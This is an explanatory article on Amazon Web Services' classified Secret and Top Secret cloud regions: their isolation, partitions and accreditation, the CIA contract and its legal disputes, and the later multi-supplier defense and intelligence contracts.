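# Amazon's Secret and Top Secret cloud regions for US intelligence and defense

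## How a classified cloud region works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, runs four groups of data centers, which it calls regions, where US intelligence agencies, the military and some contractors process classified information. Top Secret-East and Top Secret-West handle data up to the Top Secret level, and Secret-East and Secret-West handle data up to Secret. The regions opened between 2014 and 2025, and none is connected to the public internet. AWS built them mainly for the 18 organizations of the US intelligence community and for the Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). AWS says civilian agencies, research centers and private companies also use the Top Secret regions. Since 2024 the regions have also hosted AI models, starting with Anthropic's Claude.

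Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. The provider fills buildings with servers and uses software to divide them among customers, who can start or stop a rented server by sending a command. Customers pay for what they use and never touch the hardware.

### Classification and separate networks

The US government classifies information as Confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. To see classified material, a person needs both a clearance for its level and a work reason to see it. When AWS opened its first Secret region in 2017, a reader of security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security (2017), commented that Amazon already protected credit card data. Schneier replied that secure data is not the same as classified data, for which the government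 has detailed rules that differ by level.

The government gives each classification level its own network, servers and terminals. If Secret and Top Secret files shared one network, a single software flaw or mistaken permission could give users cleared only for Secret access to the Top Secret files. An analyst who works at two levels may have two computers on the desk. The military's network for Secret data is SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network.

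Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a rival provider's summary of the Pentagon's rules for Secret clouds, lists the main conditions a cloud provider must meet. The provider must use dedicated machines in facilities approved for classified work and treat the whole cloud as an enclave of SIPRNet, with no other outside connection. The ban on other connections also covers the "management plane", the systems from which operators control everything else, so an AWS engineer cannot repair a fault in a Secret region from an ordinary office laptop.

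### Regions, zones and partitions

Each region contains several Availability Zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and networking, housed in separate buildings from the other zones so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the rest running. AWS offers synchronous copying between zones in the same region, which means the system confirms that it has saved a file only when the second zone also has it. AWS also offers copying between regions, but waiting for confirmation over that distance would take too long. The second copy is therefore slightly out of date, and a customer who lost an entire region could lose the last moments of work. The two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart. AWS (2025) said it added Secret-West to provide a distant backup site and reduce delays for users in the western United States.

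AWS groups its regions into partitions, each with its own identity system. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* describes a partition as a complete version of AWS's software on its own hardware in its own data centers. AWS's *Partitions* states that every region belongs to exactly one partition and that credentials from one partition do not work in another. AWS's tools for copying data between regions also work only within a partition. A customer can use them to copy files from Top Secret-East to Top Secret-West, but not from either of those to Secret-East. An agency that works at both levels needs separate accounts and logins.

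AWS's public documentation for programmers lists two classified partitions, `aws-iso` and `aws-iso-b`, without their classification levels. AWS's *Class Region* gives two region codes for each. In AWS's published code, service addresses end in `c2s.ic.gov` for `aws-iso` and `sc2s.sgov.gov` for `aws-iso-b`. C2S was the name of the CIA's 2013 contract with AWS, which produced the first Top Secret region. The software company Red Hat, while adapting one of its products, labeled `us-iso-west-1` "TC2S" and `us-isob-east-1` "SC2S". Together these clues make it close to certain that `aws-iso` is the Top Secret partition and `aws-iso-b` is the Secret one.

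| Region | Opened | Partition | Region code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret-East | 2014 | `aws-iso` | `us-iso-east-1` |
| Top Secret-West | 2021 | `aws-iso` | `us-iso-west-1` |
| Secret-East | 2017 | `aws-iso-b` | `us-isob-east-1` |
| Secret-West | 2025 | `aws-iso-b` | `us-isob-west-1` |

AWS also lists two regions in a partition called `aws-iso-f`, whose addresses end in the intelligence community's `ic.gov`, without explaining what they are for.

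A partition can be reachable over the internet, so it isn't necessarily air-gapped. One example is GovCloud, AWS's pair of regions for sensitive but unclassified government work. AWS claims that its Top Secret regions have "complete physical and network isolation" in addition to separate accounts and addresses. This means they are isolated from public and commercial networks, but they do connect to the government's classified networks so that customers can use them.

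### Getting software in

Programmers write most software on unclassified machines, and every program needs updates, so new code has to be moved to classified systems. For years, people carried it over on discs. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes staff at the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's networking, burning CDs by hand to move data from unclassified to classified systems. In June 2025, DISA announced that its software developers could use an AWS transfer service instead.

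Such services are called cross-domain solutions, and AWS (2020) describes two types. A one-way transfer device, or diode, sends data through a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. A data guard, typically a hardened server with a separate network card for each side, allows traffic both ways and checks all of it against a set of rules. Cross-domain systems also scan for viruses, keep logs and block whatever they do not recognize.

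AWS sells its own version, AWS Diode, partly because customers may not install their own hardware in its data centers. A development team puts a file or compiled program into storage on the lower side and requests the transfer. The service delivers it to the higher side, where the team installs it. AWS describes a Navy software environment in the Secret region that grew out of earlier work in GovCloud, on the lower side. AWS has published much less about how it moves updates for its own services to the higher side.

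A program brought into a classified region may still fail to run. The installer for OpenShift, Red Hat's system for managing applications, failed in the secret partitions unless the customer supplied a custom machine image, the template from which a server starts. Red Hat changed the installer to check for the image before it begins.

### Staff and connections

The isolation also applies to people. AWS promises that cleared US citizens will support its Top Secret regions around the clock, which rules out most of its worldwide workforce. For software companies that want to sell into the regions, AWS lists US citizenship, cleared engineers and a federal contract among the requirements for access to classified networks.

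Users work at terminals in government or contractor facilities approved for classified work, on the network for their classification level. Their organization can lease a dedicated line to the region through AWS Direct Connect, which AWS offers for both the Secret and Top Secret regions. ITPro's *AWS stores US spy agency data in Secret Region* reports that agencies outside the intelligence community can use the Secret cloud if they have their own contract and access to a Secret-level network.

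### Who approves a system, and who secures it

Before classified data goes onto a system, a government official has to accept the risk in writing. The Pentagon and the intelligence community do this under separate rules.

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level. In DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, level 2 covers information approved for public release, levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to Secret. DISA assesses each cloud service and grants a provisional authorization to the service, not to the company that provides it. Missions above Secret follow other Defense Department policies, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025).

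Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs intelligence systems. Under its current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, an authorizing official decides whether a system may operate, may operate with conditions, or may not operate. This official must be a government employee and must approve each system separately at each classification level. A different person carries out the security assessment. Agencies should normally accept one another's assessments without repeating the tests. This saves work, but in an interconnected network, a risk that one agency accepts is in effect a risk for all of them. AWS holds IL6 and ICD 503 approvals for its Secret regions and an ICD 503 accreditation for the Top Secret ones.

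These approvals cover only the cloud, so the agency still needs an authority to operate for whatever it builds there. AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* divides the work for military customers. AWS is responsible for the buildings, their power and cooling, and the handling of storage media, and the customer "inherits" those protections without documenting them again. AWS and the customer share other duties, each for its own part of the system. The customer alone must secure and monitor its application, write the security plan and obtain its own official's approval. That official can read AWS's authorization documents instead of inspecting the data center.

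### A hundred servers, bought and rented

Suppose an agency needs a hundred servers for a two-year Secret project. To run them on its own premises, it first estimates its peak demand and finds the money to buy enough capacity for it. It orders the machines and prepares a room approved for Secret work, with enough power and cooling. Staff then install the machines and connect them to the Secret network. The security plan has to cover everything from the door locks to the application, and an official must approve it before the project can load its data. The agency still owns the aging servers after the project ends.

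In a Secret region, the agency starts with a contract, an account and a network link, which it may already have from earlier projects. An engineer submits a template that specifies the number and type of servers, their network settings and their encryption. AWS's software finds free machines and starts them. The agency then installs its application, writes a shorter security plan that relies on AWS's approvals for the physical layer, and asks its authorizing official for an authority to operate. Once the official grants it, the agency can load Secret data. When the project ends, the agency deletes the servers and stops paying for them.

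AWS claims that customers can start hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes, while buying them requires planning weeks or months ahead. For defense contractors, Amazon claims that setting up a new classified environment takes days, compared with months to buy hardware and build facilities. Amazon's claims cover only the supply of machines. The agency's own approval takes more time, though AWS's existing authorizations should shorten it.

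The speed also depends on AWS having already bought and installed enough servers. In a commercial region, a huge number of customers share a pool of servers. A Secret region's pool is presumably much smaller, so a sudden request for thousands of specialized machines could still mean a wait. A project that keeps its servers busy for many years might also find it cheaper to own them.

### Limits

New services generally reach the classified regions after the commercial ones because AWS has to move them across the air gap and get them approved. AWS says it generally aims to bring new services to all its regions within 12 months, depending on demand and other factors, but that policy doesn't show how long the classified regions have actually waited. Customers also have less outside software to choose from than in the commercial regions. AWS's software marketplace in the Secret region opened with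 170 products from 30 vendors.

Much about the regions is unpublished. AWS says they have "multiple" Availability Zones but does not say how many. Neither AWS nor the government discloses the sites' addresses or computing capacity, although one entry in the developer documentation places `us-isob-east-1` in Ohio. AWS says it cannot name many of its military customers, and it provides the Secret region's service catalog through its sales staff. Outsiders must therefore take claims about reliability and security largely on trust, or rely on the government's approval as indirect evidence.

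An air gap blocks attackers who come in over the internet but does little against people who are already inside. CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored cybersecurity information center, cites the WikiLeaks releases and Edward Snowden among the major leaks of classified information. Snowden was a contractor with authorized access to the National Security Agency's systems. ODNI's directive therefore requires agencies to assume that threats exist within their networks and to keep verifying users after they log in.

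Faulty or malicious software can arrive by the approved route. OPSWAT's *Into the Breach* warns that attackers hide malware in ordinary file types and routine updates to carry it from a lower network to a higher one. OPSWAT sells products that counter this threat, so it has an interest in stressing it, but the mechanism is real. A diode that carries traffic only inward would make it hard for such malware to send secrets out, but it could still corrupt data or shut systems down.

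AWS also cannot control the customer's mistakes. If an agency gives every member of a project access to a folder meant for five people, the region will serve the files to all of them, because each request comes from a valid account on the right network. Neither AWS nor the government publishes a record of security incidents in the regions, so outsiders cannot tell how often this happens.

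## The CIA contract and the first two regions, 2012 to 2017

### Why the CIA went to a commercial supplier

Before 2013 the CIA relied on several small private clouds, each for a narrow purpose, according to FCW's *Sources* (2013), the trade-press report that revealed the Amazon contract. Other intelligence agencies also ran their own systems. In 2011 the intelligence community's leaders outlined a plan for a few large agencies to supply shared computing services to the rest. Government Executive's *The Details About the CIA's Deal With Amazon* links the plan to the intelligence gaps before the September 11, 2001, attacks, which officials hoped to avoid repeating by making information easier to share. The National Security Agency (NSA) built its own private cloud, while the CIA wanted to buy one. Gus Hunt, the CIA's chief technology officer, said in October 2011 that he hoped to bring commercial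 providers' clouds into the classified environment, according to InformationWeek's *Amazon-CIA Deal Would Fit Intel Community Strategy*.

Outside experts told FCW that the deal made sense because budgets were tightening across the government, but a former intelligence official told Government Executive that money was not the leading factor. "We decided we needed to buy innovation," the official said. The intelligence agencies spent $8 billion on information technology in 2013 and could probably have built their own cloud without much trouble from Congress, but they would have struggled to keep improving it as fast as a commercial provider could. AWS made more than 200 small improvements to its platform in 2013, and the CIA expected to receive later ones as they came out.

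In an interview segment sponsored by AWS, Hunt later gave four reasons for the deal: speed, the handling of very large data sets, innovation and security. SiliconANGLE's *CIA's former CTO reveals reasons for the agency's transition to cloud* (2018) summarizes the segment. The security reason may partly reflect hindsight, since the cloud turned out to be safer than people had first thought, according to the same summary.

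### The competition

The CIA issued its request for proposals for Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) on June 15, 2012. It wanted one company to install and run a copy of its public cloud on government premises. Agencies would then buy computing through task orders, individual purchases under the main contract. This meant a change of strategy for Amazon. *Amazon shifted strategy in pursuit of CIA contract* (Greene, 2013) reported that the CIA would be the first AWS customer to have the servers on its own property.

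Five companies submitted proposals. Two of them, Microsoft and AT&T, protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency that hears complaints about federal contracts. They objected to requirements that bidders be established providers with a large public cloud already running. The CIA removed the challenged language, and GAO dismissed both protests in August 2012 without ruling on the objections.

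The CIA narrowed the field to Amazon, IBM and a third company, and signed with AWS on February 14, 2013. IBM protested twelve days later. None of this was public until FCW reported it in March. The CIA declined to comment, although Hunt had told a conference in February, "Think Amazon – that model really works."

FCW reported that the contract was worth up to $600 million over ten years, and most later coverage repeated that. GAO's decision on IBM's protest, *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), describes the $600 million as the ceiling for the base period of about five years. If so, the full ten years could have been worth more.

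The CIA scored the two main bids as follows. GAO blacked out some of the prices, but they appear in the later court opinion.

| | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Technical approach (demonstration) | Very good | Marginal |
| Technical approach (written) | Exceptional | Very good |
| Service guarantees | Very good | Satisfactory |
| Management | Satisfactory | Very good |
| Confidence from past performance | High | Moderate |
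| Security | Pass | Pass |
| Proposed price | $149.06 million | $64.8 million |
| Price after CIA adjustments | $148.06 million | $93.9 million |
| Guaranteed minimum payment | $25 million | $39 million |
| Overall risk | Low | High |

The prices cover setting up the cloud and running six hypothetical workloads during the base period. They are useful for comparing the bids but not for predicting what the agencies would spend.

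### GAO sides with IBM

On June 6, 2013, GAO upheld IBM's protest on two points. The more complicated one concerned Scenario 5, a workload in which a large cluster of computers splits up the processing of 100 terabytes of data. The CIA told bidders to assume that the machines would be busy all the time. In its first proposal, IBM priced a full year of continuous processing, as the other bidders did in theirs. In its final proposal, it priced a single run of about 36 hours. A year has room for 243 such runs, so the CIA used IBM's price list to price 243 runs and raised IBM's total accordingly.

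GAO ruled that IBM had waited too long to argue that one run was enough, but it faulted the CIA's price comparison. Amazon had priced a year of machine time without stating how long one run would take on its machines, so the CIA was comparing IBM's price for 243 runs with Amazon's price for an unknown number of runs.

The other point concerned a clause requiring bidders to certify that they would undertake to keep any software they supplied free of viruses. After choosing Amazon, the CIA agreed to limit the clause to software that Amazon itself developed and provided, even though Amazon also planned to supply open-source software and other companies' programs. The contracting officer testified that the CIA would have objected if it had looked at the change more closely. In GAO's view, the CIA had relaxed a material requirement for Amazon alone.

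GAO rejected IBM's other main complaints, including one about auto-scaling, which automatically adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes. The CIA doubted that IBM's public cloud could do this for applications that customers brought themselves. GAO thought IBM might well have the capability but agreed that IBM had never clearly said so. IBM also pointed to five reported Amazon outages in 2012. GAO accepted the CIA's answer that the news reports contained too little information to justify a lower score.

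GAO recommended a new round of bidding. The CIA reopened the competition on July 9 and asked for revised bids by August 16 (Jackson Kelly, *Short Takes*, 2013). Amazon took part but sued the government to stop the rebidding.

### The court sides with Amazon

Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for Amazon on October 7, 2013. Wheeler (2013), in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, explained that a losing bidder must show both a mistake and a substantial chance of winning without it. In his view, IBM had no such chance. The CIA official who chose the winner had already decided that Amazon's technical advantages were worth an extra $54 million. She also doubted that IBM's price advantage was as large as it looked. IBM's guaranteed minimum was about twice the expected first-year bill, and its terms let it seek a new deal later if orders stayed low.

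Wheeler accepted the CIA's explanation for Scenario 5, that it had deliberately left speed unspecified so each company could propose its own best practice. He also accused IBM of changing its price to gain either a price advantage or grounds for a protest if it lost, which IBM strongly denied. The evidence was circumstantial. IBM had asked about the instructions, followed the usual reading in its first bid, and then switched with no explanation in the record.

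Wheeler thought the virus clause had done IBM no harm, because IBM had proposed similar limits on its own responsibility for other companies' software. Even if GAO was right on both points, he considered a whole new competition excessive. By then the CIA had given IBM a 45-page debriefing, so Amazon would in effect have had to bid against its own winning offer.

Wheeler argued more convincingly about IBM's chances than about Scenario 5. Nobody established how many runs Amazon's price covered, so a corrected comparison could have widened or narrowed the $54 million gap. But IBM's technical demonstration was poor regardless of that calculation, and a better price alone might not have made up for it.

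### The Top Secret region opens

The region now called Top Secret-East went online in the summer of 2014, less than ten months after the ruling, according to a source quoted in Nextgov's *CIA’s Amazon-Built Cloud Goes Live* (2014). Doug Wolfe, then the CIA's chief information officer, said the agency had provided only concrete pads and electricity and AWS had supplied the rest. Defense One's *CIA's Cloud is 'Pretty Close' to Invincible, CIO Says* (2017) describes three geographically dispersed Availability Zones.

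The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces maps and analyzes imagery, was the first agency to move into the region. It began with the basic parts of Map of the World, a system that lets analysts see intelligence from many sources on a map. NGA hoped other agencies would eventually replace their own mapping portals with it. The contractor Lockheed Martin added a shared portal for Esri's mapping software in early 2015, according to its announcement, *Intelligence In The Cloud* (2015). The National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites, had picked five applications to move, including its internal business software.

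Other agencies were slower to adopt the cloud. In February 2015, Wolfe admitted that adoption was "behind where we hoped to be." AIwire's *Spy Agency Adding Capabilities to its AWS Cloud* (2015), which reported his remarks, gave lingering security worries as one likely reason. Technology companies complained that the CIA had tied itself to a single supplier. Wolfe played this down, but he said the agency wanted to avoid proprietary tools that would leave it in a "cul-de-sac."

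There were also technical problems. At a conference in June 2015, an engineer at the defense contractor Raytheon said that auto-scaling was not working properly and that she expected fixes within six months (Darrow, 2015, *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud*). The fault was awkward for Amazon because the CIA had marked IBM down over the same feature.

### Figures and praise

The most specific claims about benefits come from John Edwards, Wolfe's successor, who spoke at an AWS event in June 2017. Nextgov's *CIA CIO* (2017) reports that he said the CIA used to need 180 days to set up one server and now needed minutes. Only part of that improvement came from AWS, because the CIA had already cut the wait to 60 days through virtualization, which lets one physical machine do the work of several.

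Edwards also said that more than 4,000 developers were using the cloud and that adoption was growing by 208 percent a year. That rate is hard to interpret without a starting figure, and the region had been open for only three years. A classified software marketplace offered about 100 applications, with 70 more on the way. Developers could try one on real data within minutes, while the old purchasing process often took nine months to get them that far.

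NGA reported cutting its usual security process from 90 days to two weeks. Its security manager credited using services that other agencies had already set up, and NGA had adopted new risk-management rules at about the same time. The cloud probably helped, but the figure doesn't show how much. All these numbers come from the agencies themselves, and none measures money saved.

The rest is mostly praise, much of it given at Amazon's own conferences. Edwards called the contract "the best decision we've ever made" and the cloud's security "pretty close" to invincible. A year later another CIA official, Sean Roche, called the project "nothing short of transformational," according to Bloomberg's *CIA Tech Official Calls Amazon Cloud Project `Transformational'* (2018). At an AWS conference in 2024, the CIA's La'Naia Jones said the agency would not be where it was if AWS had not taken the risk a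 decade earlier. Nextgov's *A decade-old risk led to ‘phenomenal partnership’* quotes similar praise from her counterpart at the NSA but gives no figures on performance or cost.

The agencies' purchases are better evidence that they were satisfied. The CIA kept AWS as one of five suppliers when it replaced C2S with a larger contract, C2E, in 2020. But the agencies did not make the wholesale move that some people expected in 2014. Amazon's *AWS announces $1 billion cloud incentive program for U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in 2026, says that "many workloads have yet to migrate" and offers agencies credits to move them.

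### The Secret Region

AWS opened its second classified region, now called Secret-East, on November 20, 2017. Much military and intelligence work takes place at the Secret level, and the region let agencies use the same AWS tools there as at Top Secret. It opened with a provisional authorization for the Pentagon's Impact Level 6, which AWS later extended to 11 more services.

Press accounts differed on whether the new region belonged to the CIA's $600 million C2S contract. AWS's announcement, which Forno (2017) copied to a mailing list on launch day as *Announcing the New AWS Secret Region*, largely settles the question. Intelligence agencies could buy services in the region through C2S, but other government customers needed separate contracts that would "not be part of the IC's C2S contract." AWS did not say who had paid to build the region.

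Microsoft had announced a rival, Azure Government Secret, on October 17, a month before Amazon's launch. But two Azure Government Secret regions were still in private preview, a limited trial for selected customers, in April 2019, according to a Microsoft list of announcements. AWS could therefore claim to be the only commercial provider with regions for every level from unclassified to Top Secret.

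Some people were uneasy about leaving secrets with Amazon. Greene found in 2013 that competitors and even some corporate buyers still dismissed AWS as technology from an online bookseller. When the Secret Region opened, a commenter on Schneier's blog worried about the connections between Amazon's storage and its users, especially if officials started working from home, but the air gap made it impossible to log in from there. Amazon owned and ran the Top Secret region's servers, but they were on CIA property, protected by the agency's guards.

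The launch came days after a security researcher revealed that nearly ten years of internet surveillance data collected for the Department of Defense was unprotected in Amazon's S3 storage service (Rama, 2017). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces new ‘Secret’ cloud region for US intelligence agencies* (2017) blamed a contractor for that exposure and attributed several similar cases to people who had set up the service incorrectly. Amazon's systems had not failed, and the data was in the commercial cloud, where a wrong setting can open a folder to anyone on the internet. In the Secret Region, the same mistake could expose files only to people already on a Secret-level network.

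## More regions, rival suppliers and new customers, 2018 to 2026

### The CIA adds four suppliers

In 2018, AWS was still the only commercial cloud company approved to work at every classification level. The following March, the CIA told companies that it planned to replace C2S, its 2013 contract with AWS, with a much larger contract that it valued at "tens of billions" of dollars. Levinson reported in *CIA's Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B* that this time the agency wanted to buy from "multiple commercial vendors."

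The CIA signed the new contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), in November 2020. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) listed AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle as the winners. The CIA would not confirm the names or number of companies, according to Cornillie in *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*. The agency never published an exact ceiling, so "tens of billions" over 15 years remains the best public estimate. *CIA Issues Draft Requirements for Commercial Cloud Computing Contracts* (Edwards, 2020) described a five-year base period and two five-year options, so the CIA need not stay for all 15 years.

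A place on C2E gives a company the right to bid on each task order that an agency issues for cloud services. Forrester's *The DoD Announces The Winners For Its $9B JWCC Contract* points out that the orders come at different classification levels, so a company without Top Secret approval can still win less sensitive work. AWS started with a large advantage because in 2020 it alone held all the necessary approvals, and agencies could keep buying from it through C2S until 2023. Microsoft announced in August 2021 that its Top Secret cloud was generally available. The public record doesn't show how the agencies have divided their C2E orders since then.

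### The Pentagon tries one supplier, then four

The Department of Defense, by contrast, first planned to give one company up to $10 billion of work through its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. The department opened bidding in 2018, and Oracle, IBM and Amazon all brought legal challenges. In June 2019, the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, warned that more delay would harm troops and disrupt military commands' plans (Eversden, 2019, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*).

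Microsoft won JEDI that October. AWS sued, and in February 2020 it obtained a court order that stopped Microsoft's work. The Pentagon canceled the contract on July 6, 2021, saying it no longer met the department's needs. According to CRN's *AWS Wins Out Over Microsoft For $10B NSA Cloud Contract*, the Pentagon at first believed only AWS and Microsoft could meet the requirements of a replacement contract, but promised to check whether other large American providers could too.

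On December 7, 2022, the Pentagon chose AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract worth up to $9 billion, according to *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor* (Demarest, 2022). The contract covers all classification levels. Some press reports call it a ten-year contract, but the Department of Defense contract document sets a three-year base period, which ended in November 2025, and two optional years that could extend the contract to November 2027.

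### Ceilings, orders and money

The $9 billion caps the Pentagon's total orders from all four companies. Perez's *DISA Reports Growth in JWCC Cloud Orders* and MeriTalk reported later order totals from officials at DISA, the Pentagon's networking agency. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) showed how much money the Pentagon had committed, using contract data from the research company GovTribe.

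| JWCC figure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, 2022 | $9 billion | The most the Pentagon may order |
| Orders as of fiscal 2025 | More than $3.9 billion | All orders to that point |
| Orders as of June 2026 | Just over $7.2 billion | The full lifetime value of 205 task orders |
| Obligations as of September 2026 | About $1 billion | Money the Pentagon has formally committed |
| AWS's share of obligations | $564 million, or 55% | |
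| Microsoft's share of obligations | $291 million, or 28% | |

The $7.2 billion in orders and the $1 billion in obligations measure different things. A task order can run for several years, and the Pentagon usually commits money to it in stages. Public data also lags because the Pentagon can delay publishing its awards for up to 90 days.

The Missile Defense Agency gave AWS an order worth $398 million over two and a half years, according to OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026). That is the value of the whole order, so it can't be added to the $564 million already obligated. The published totals don't separate classified from unclassified work, so AWS's share of the Secret and Top Secret orders could be higher or lower than its 55 percent share of JWCC as a whole.

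DISA is preparing a successor called JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core. In September 2026 it asked for bids, due October 6, for work worth up to $21.6 billion over as many as ten years. Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reported that the competition is open to US-based "hyperscale" providers, the companies that run very large cloud networks, and covers unclassified through Top Secret data. DISA had told MeriTalk that it expected to choose the winners between July and September 2027, shortly before JWCC's last option year would end. A companion contract, Premier, will bring in smaller cloud companies and software suppliers. Emerging companies will be able to join Premier while still seeking security approval, so customers can evaluate their products earlier.

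### The NSA chooses AWS twice

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems, still wanted a single supplier. Its contract, code-named WildandStormy, is mainly for Top Secret work. GAO's *Microsoft Corporation* (2021), a ruling by the congressional audit agency on Microsoft's protest, describes the competition in unusual detail. The contract had a maximum value of $10 billion over ten years and a guaranteed minimum of $1 million.

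Four companies entered the NSA's competition, and each had to run the agency's test software on its commercial cloud within set time limits. Only AWS and Microsoft reached the second round. Microsoft offered data centers that it already had or was building, which other intelligence agencies would also use. AWS offered to build new Top Secret regions for the NSA alone.

AWS bid $482 million for the first set of task orders, and Microsoft bid $422 million. The real difference was probably larger, because Microsoft's price seems to have covered more months of Top Secret service. Each company priced that service from the date it expected to open it, and Microsoft promised an earlier date. The NSA still chose AWS in July 2021 because it judged that AWS's technical and management plans were worth the extra money.

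GAO upheld Microsoft's protest in October after finding two serious mistakes in the NSA's evaluation. The evaluators believed a contract between Microsoft and DISA would force every new Top Secret service to pass through DISA first. No such contract existed, and the NSA later admitted it had assumed there was one. The evaluators also praised AWS for its short network delays, but AWS had counted only the time light takes to travel through optical fiber, while Microsoft's figures also included the delay from routers and other equipment.

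GAO also accepted the NSA's reasoning that a cloud reserved for one agency has advantages. Microsoft complained that the NSA had never announced this preference. GAO found it reasonable for the NSA to worry that several agencies might compete for the same machines, especially since Microsoft had not explained how it would prioritize them.

The NSA reevaluated the bids and chose AWS again in April 2022. GovCon Wire's *NSA Reissues Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Contract Award to AWS* (2022) relayed a report that Microsoft did not protest again. The press often calls this a $10 billion contract, but that is the maximum, and AWS bid less than 5 percent of it for the first orders. The two unexplained regions in AWS's `aws-iso-f` partition could be the ones it promised the NSA, although AWS doesn't say so in its documentation.

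### One supplier or several

A single cloud is simpler to run because staff learn one set of tools, security officials review one platform, and programs can share data without moving it between companies. Large orders can also bring larger discounts. These advantages matter more for classified work, because each additional supplier has to build isolated data centers, hire cleared staff and get approval for the whole system. The government presumably pays for some of that duplication through higher prices.

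Agencies that use several clouds also have to make them work together. In 2019 the CIA told companies it would seek expert advice on cloud architecture and integration under C2E. The work statement for JWCC's successor has separate sections on connecting different clouds, moving data between them and managing them centrally.

In June 2026 the Department of the Navy explained why it wanted several suppliers when it placed a JWCC order with each of the four companies. It expects competition to lower prices and encourage new features. Navy and Marine Corps programs can choose whichever cloud suits them, and the Navy will depend less on any one network. Smith (2026), in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders*, explains that each order combines all of the Navy's purchases from one company. This lets the Navy seek bulk discounts from all four, though it could probably get a bigger discount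 by giving all its business to one.

Dependence on one supplier is a longer-term worry. A program that uses that supplier's databases and security tools can be expensive to move, which weakens the customer's bargaining position when the contract ends. Jeff Marshall, who runs DISA's hosting and computing office, told MeriTalk that DISA no longer wants to hand over control of mature systems.

Not all four suppliers on the contract bid for every order. The Missile Defense Agency's $398 million order had one bidder. At the request of the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains ships, DISA gave AWS a $76 million order and Microsoft a $65 million order, both without competition, to move existing applications to their clouds. A small company, G2 Ops, protested both. GAO ruled in the AWS case that G2 Ops could not challenge the lack of competition because it did not hold a JWCC contract.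 Both orders survived the protests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026).

The resilience argument also depends on how agencies use the contracts. If AWS fails, a Microsoft contract helps only programs that have already copied their data to Microsoft's cloud and adapted their software to run there. Many programs will probably find that too expensive and use a backup region from their current provider instead.

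The clearest benefit so far is that the Pentagon got a working contract. Breaking Defense (2021) described the NSA dispute as another example of the government's trouble with very large single-supplier cloud deals. When one company wins all the work, the loser has a strong reason to sue. JEDI collapsed after three years, and the NSA lost about nine months. JWCC still attracts protests, but G2 Ops was contesting individual orders and could not have ended the whole contract. It is harder to judge whether competition has lowered prices without public figures comparing what agencies pay under each arrangement.

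### A second region at each level

AWS added more classified regions while its rivals were gaining approvals. It launched Top Secret-West in late 2021, seven years after opening Top Secret-East in Northern Virginia. FedScoop's *Amazon launches second region dedicated to ‘Top Secret’ government work* noted that Microsoft already offered Top Secret service from several widely separated regions. Microsoft therefore had the better geographic spread for a few months, although AWS had offered Top Secret service first.

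Secret customers waited longer for a second region. AWS announced Secret-West in June 2025, in *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, and opened it on October 22. Until then, AWS had only one Secret region, so a customer that wanted a distant backup at that level needed its own data center or another cloud provider. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said Secret-West would serve as a backup site for applications needed in combat.

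Adding Availability Zones to Secret-East could not have provided a distant backup. Zones in one region are fairly close together, so a major storm or regional power failure could affect several at once. They also rely on some of the same software.

A fault in AWS's commercial cloud showed the software problem two days before Secret-West opened. AWS (2025) reported that a mistake in the system that translates names into network addresses had disrupted a widely used database service and several others in its Northern Virginia region. Extra zones could not solve this because programs in every zone used the same regional service. A customer with a working copy of its system in another region could have switched to that copy.

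To prepare for such a switch, the customer must copy its data regularly, keep enough computing capacity available in the second region and practice moving users across. Even then, if the customer sends a faulty update to both regions, both copies of its application may break. An intruder with a powerful enough account could also damage both copies, since the two regions belong to the same partition and accept the same credentials.

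### The $50 billion pledge

On November 24, 2025, a month after Secret-West opened, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for the US government, largely to meet demand for AI. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities* (2025) reported that the plan would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the electrical output of a large nuclear reactor. The plan covers the Top Secret, Secret and unclassified GovCloud regions.

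Amazon plans to spend this money on construction and equipment. It is not a government contract, and "up to" means Amazon could spend less. Amazon has not said how much of the capacity will go to the classified regions. If most of it goes to GovCloud, the effect on Secret and Top Secret customers could be much smaller than one would expect from the headline figure.

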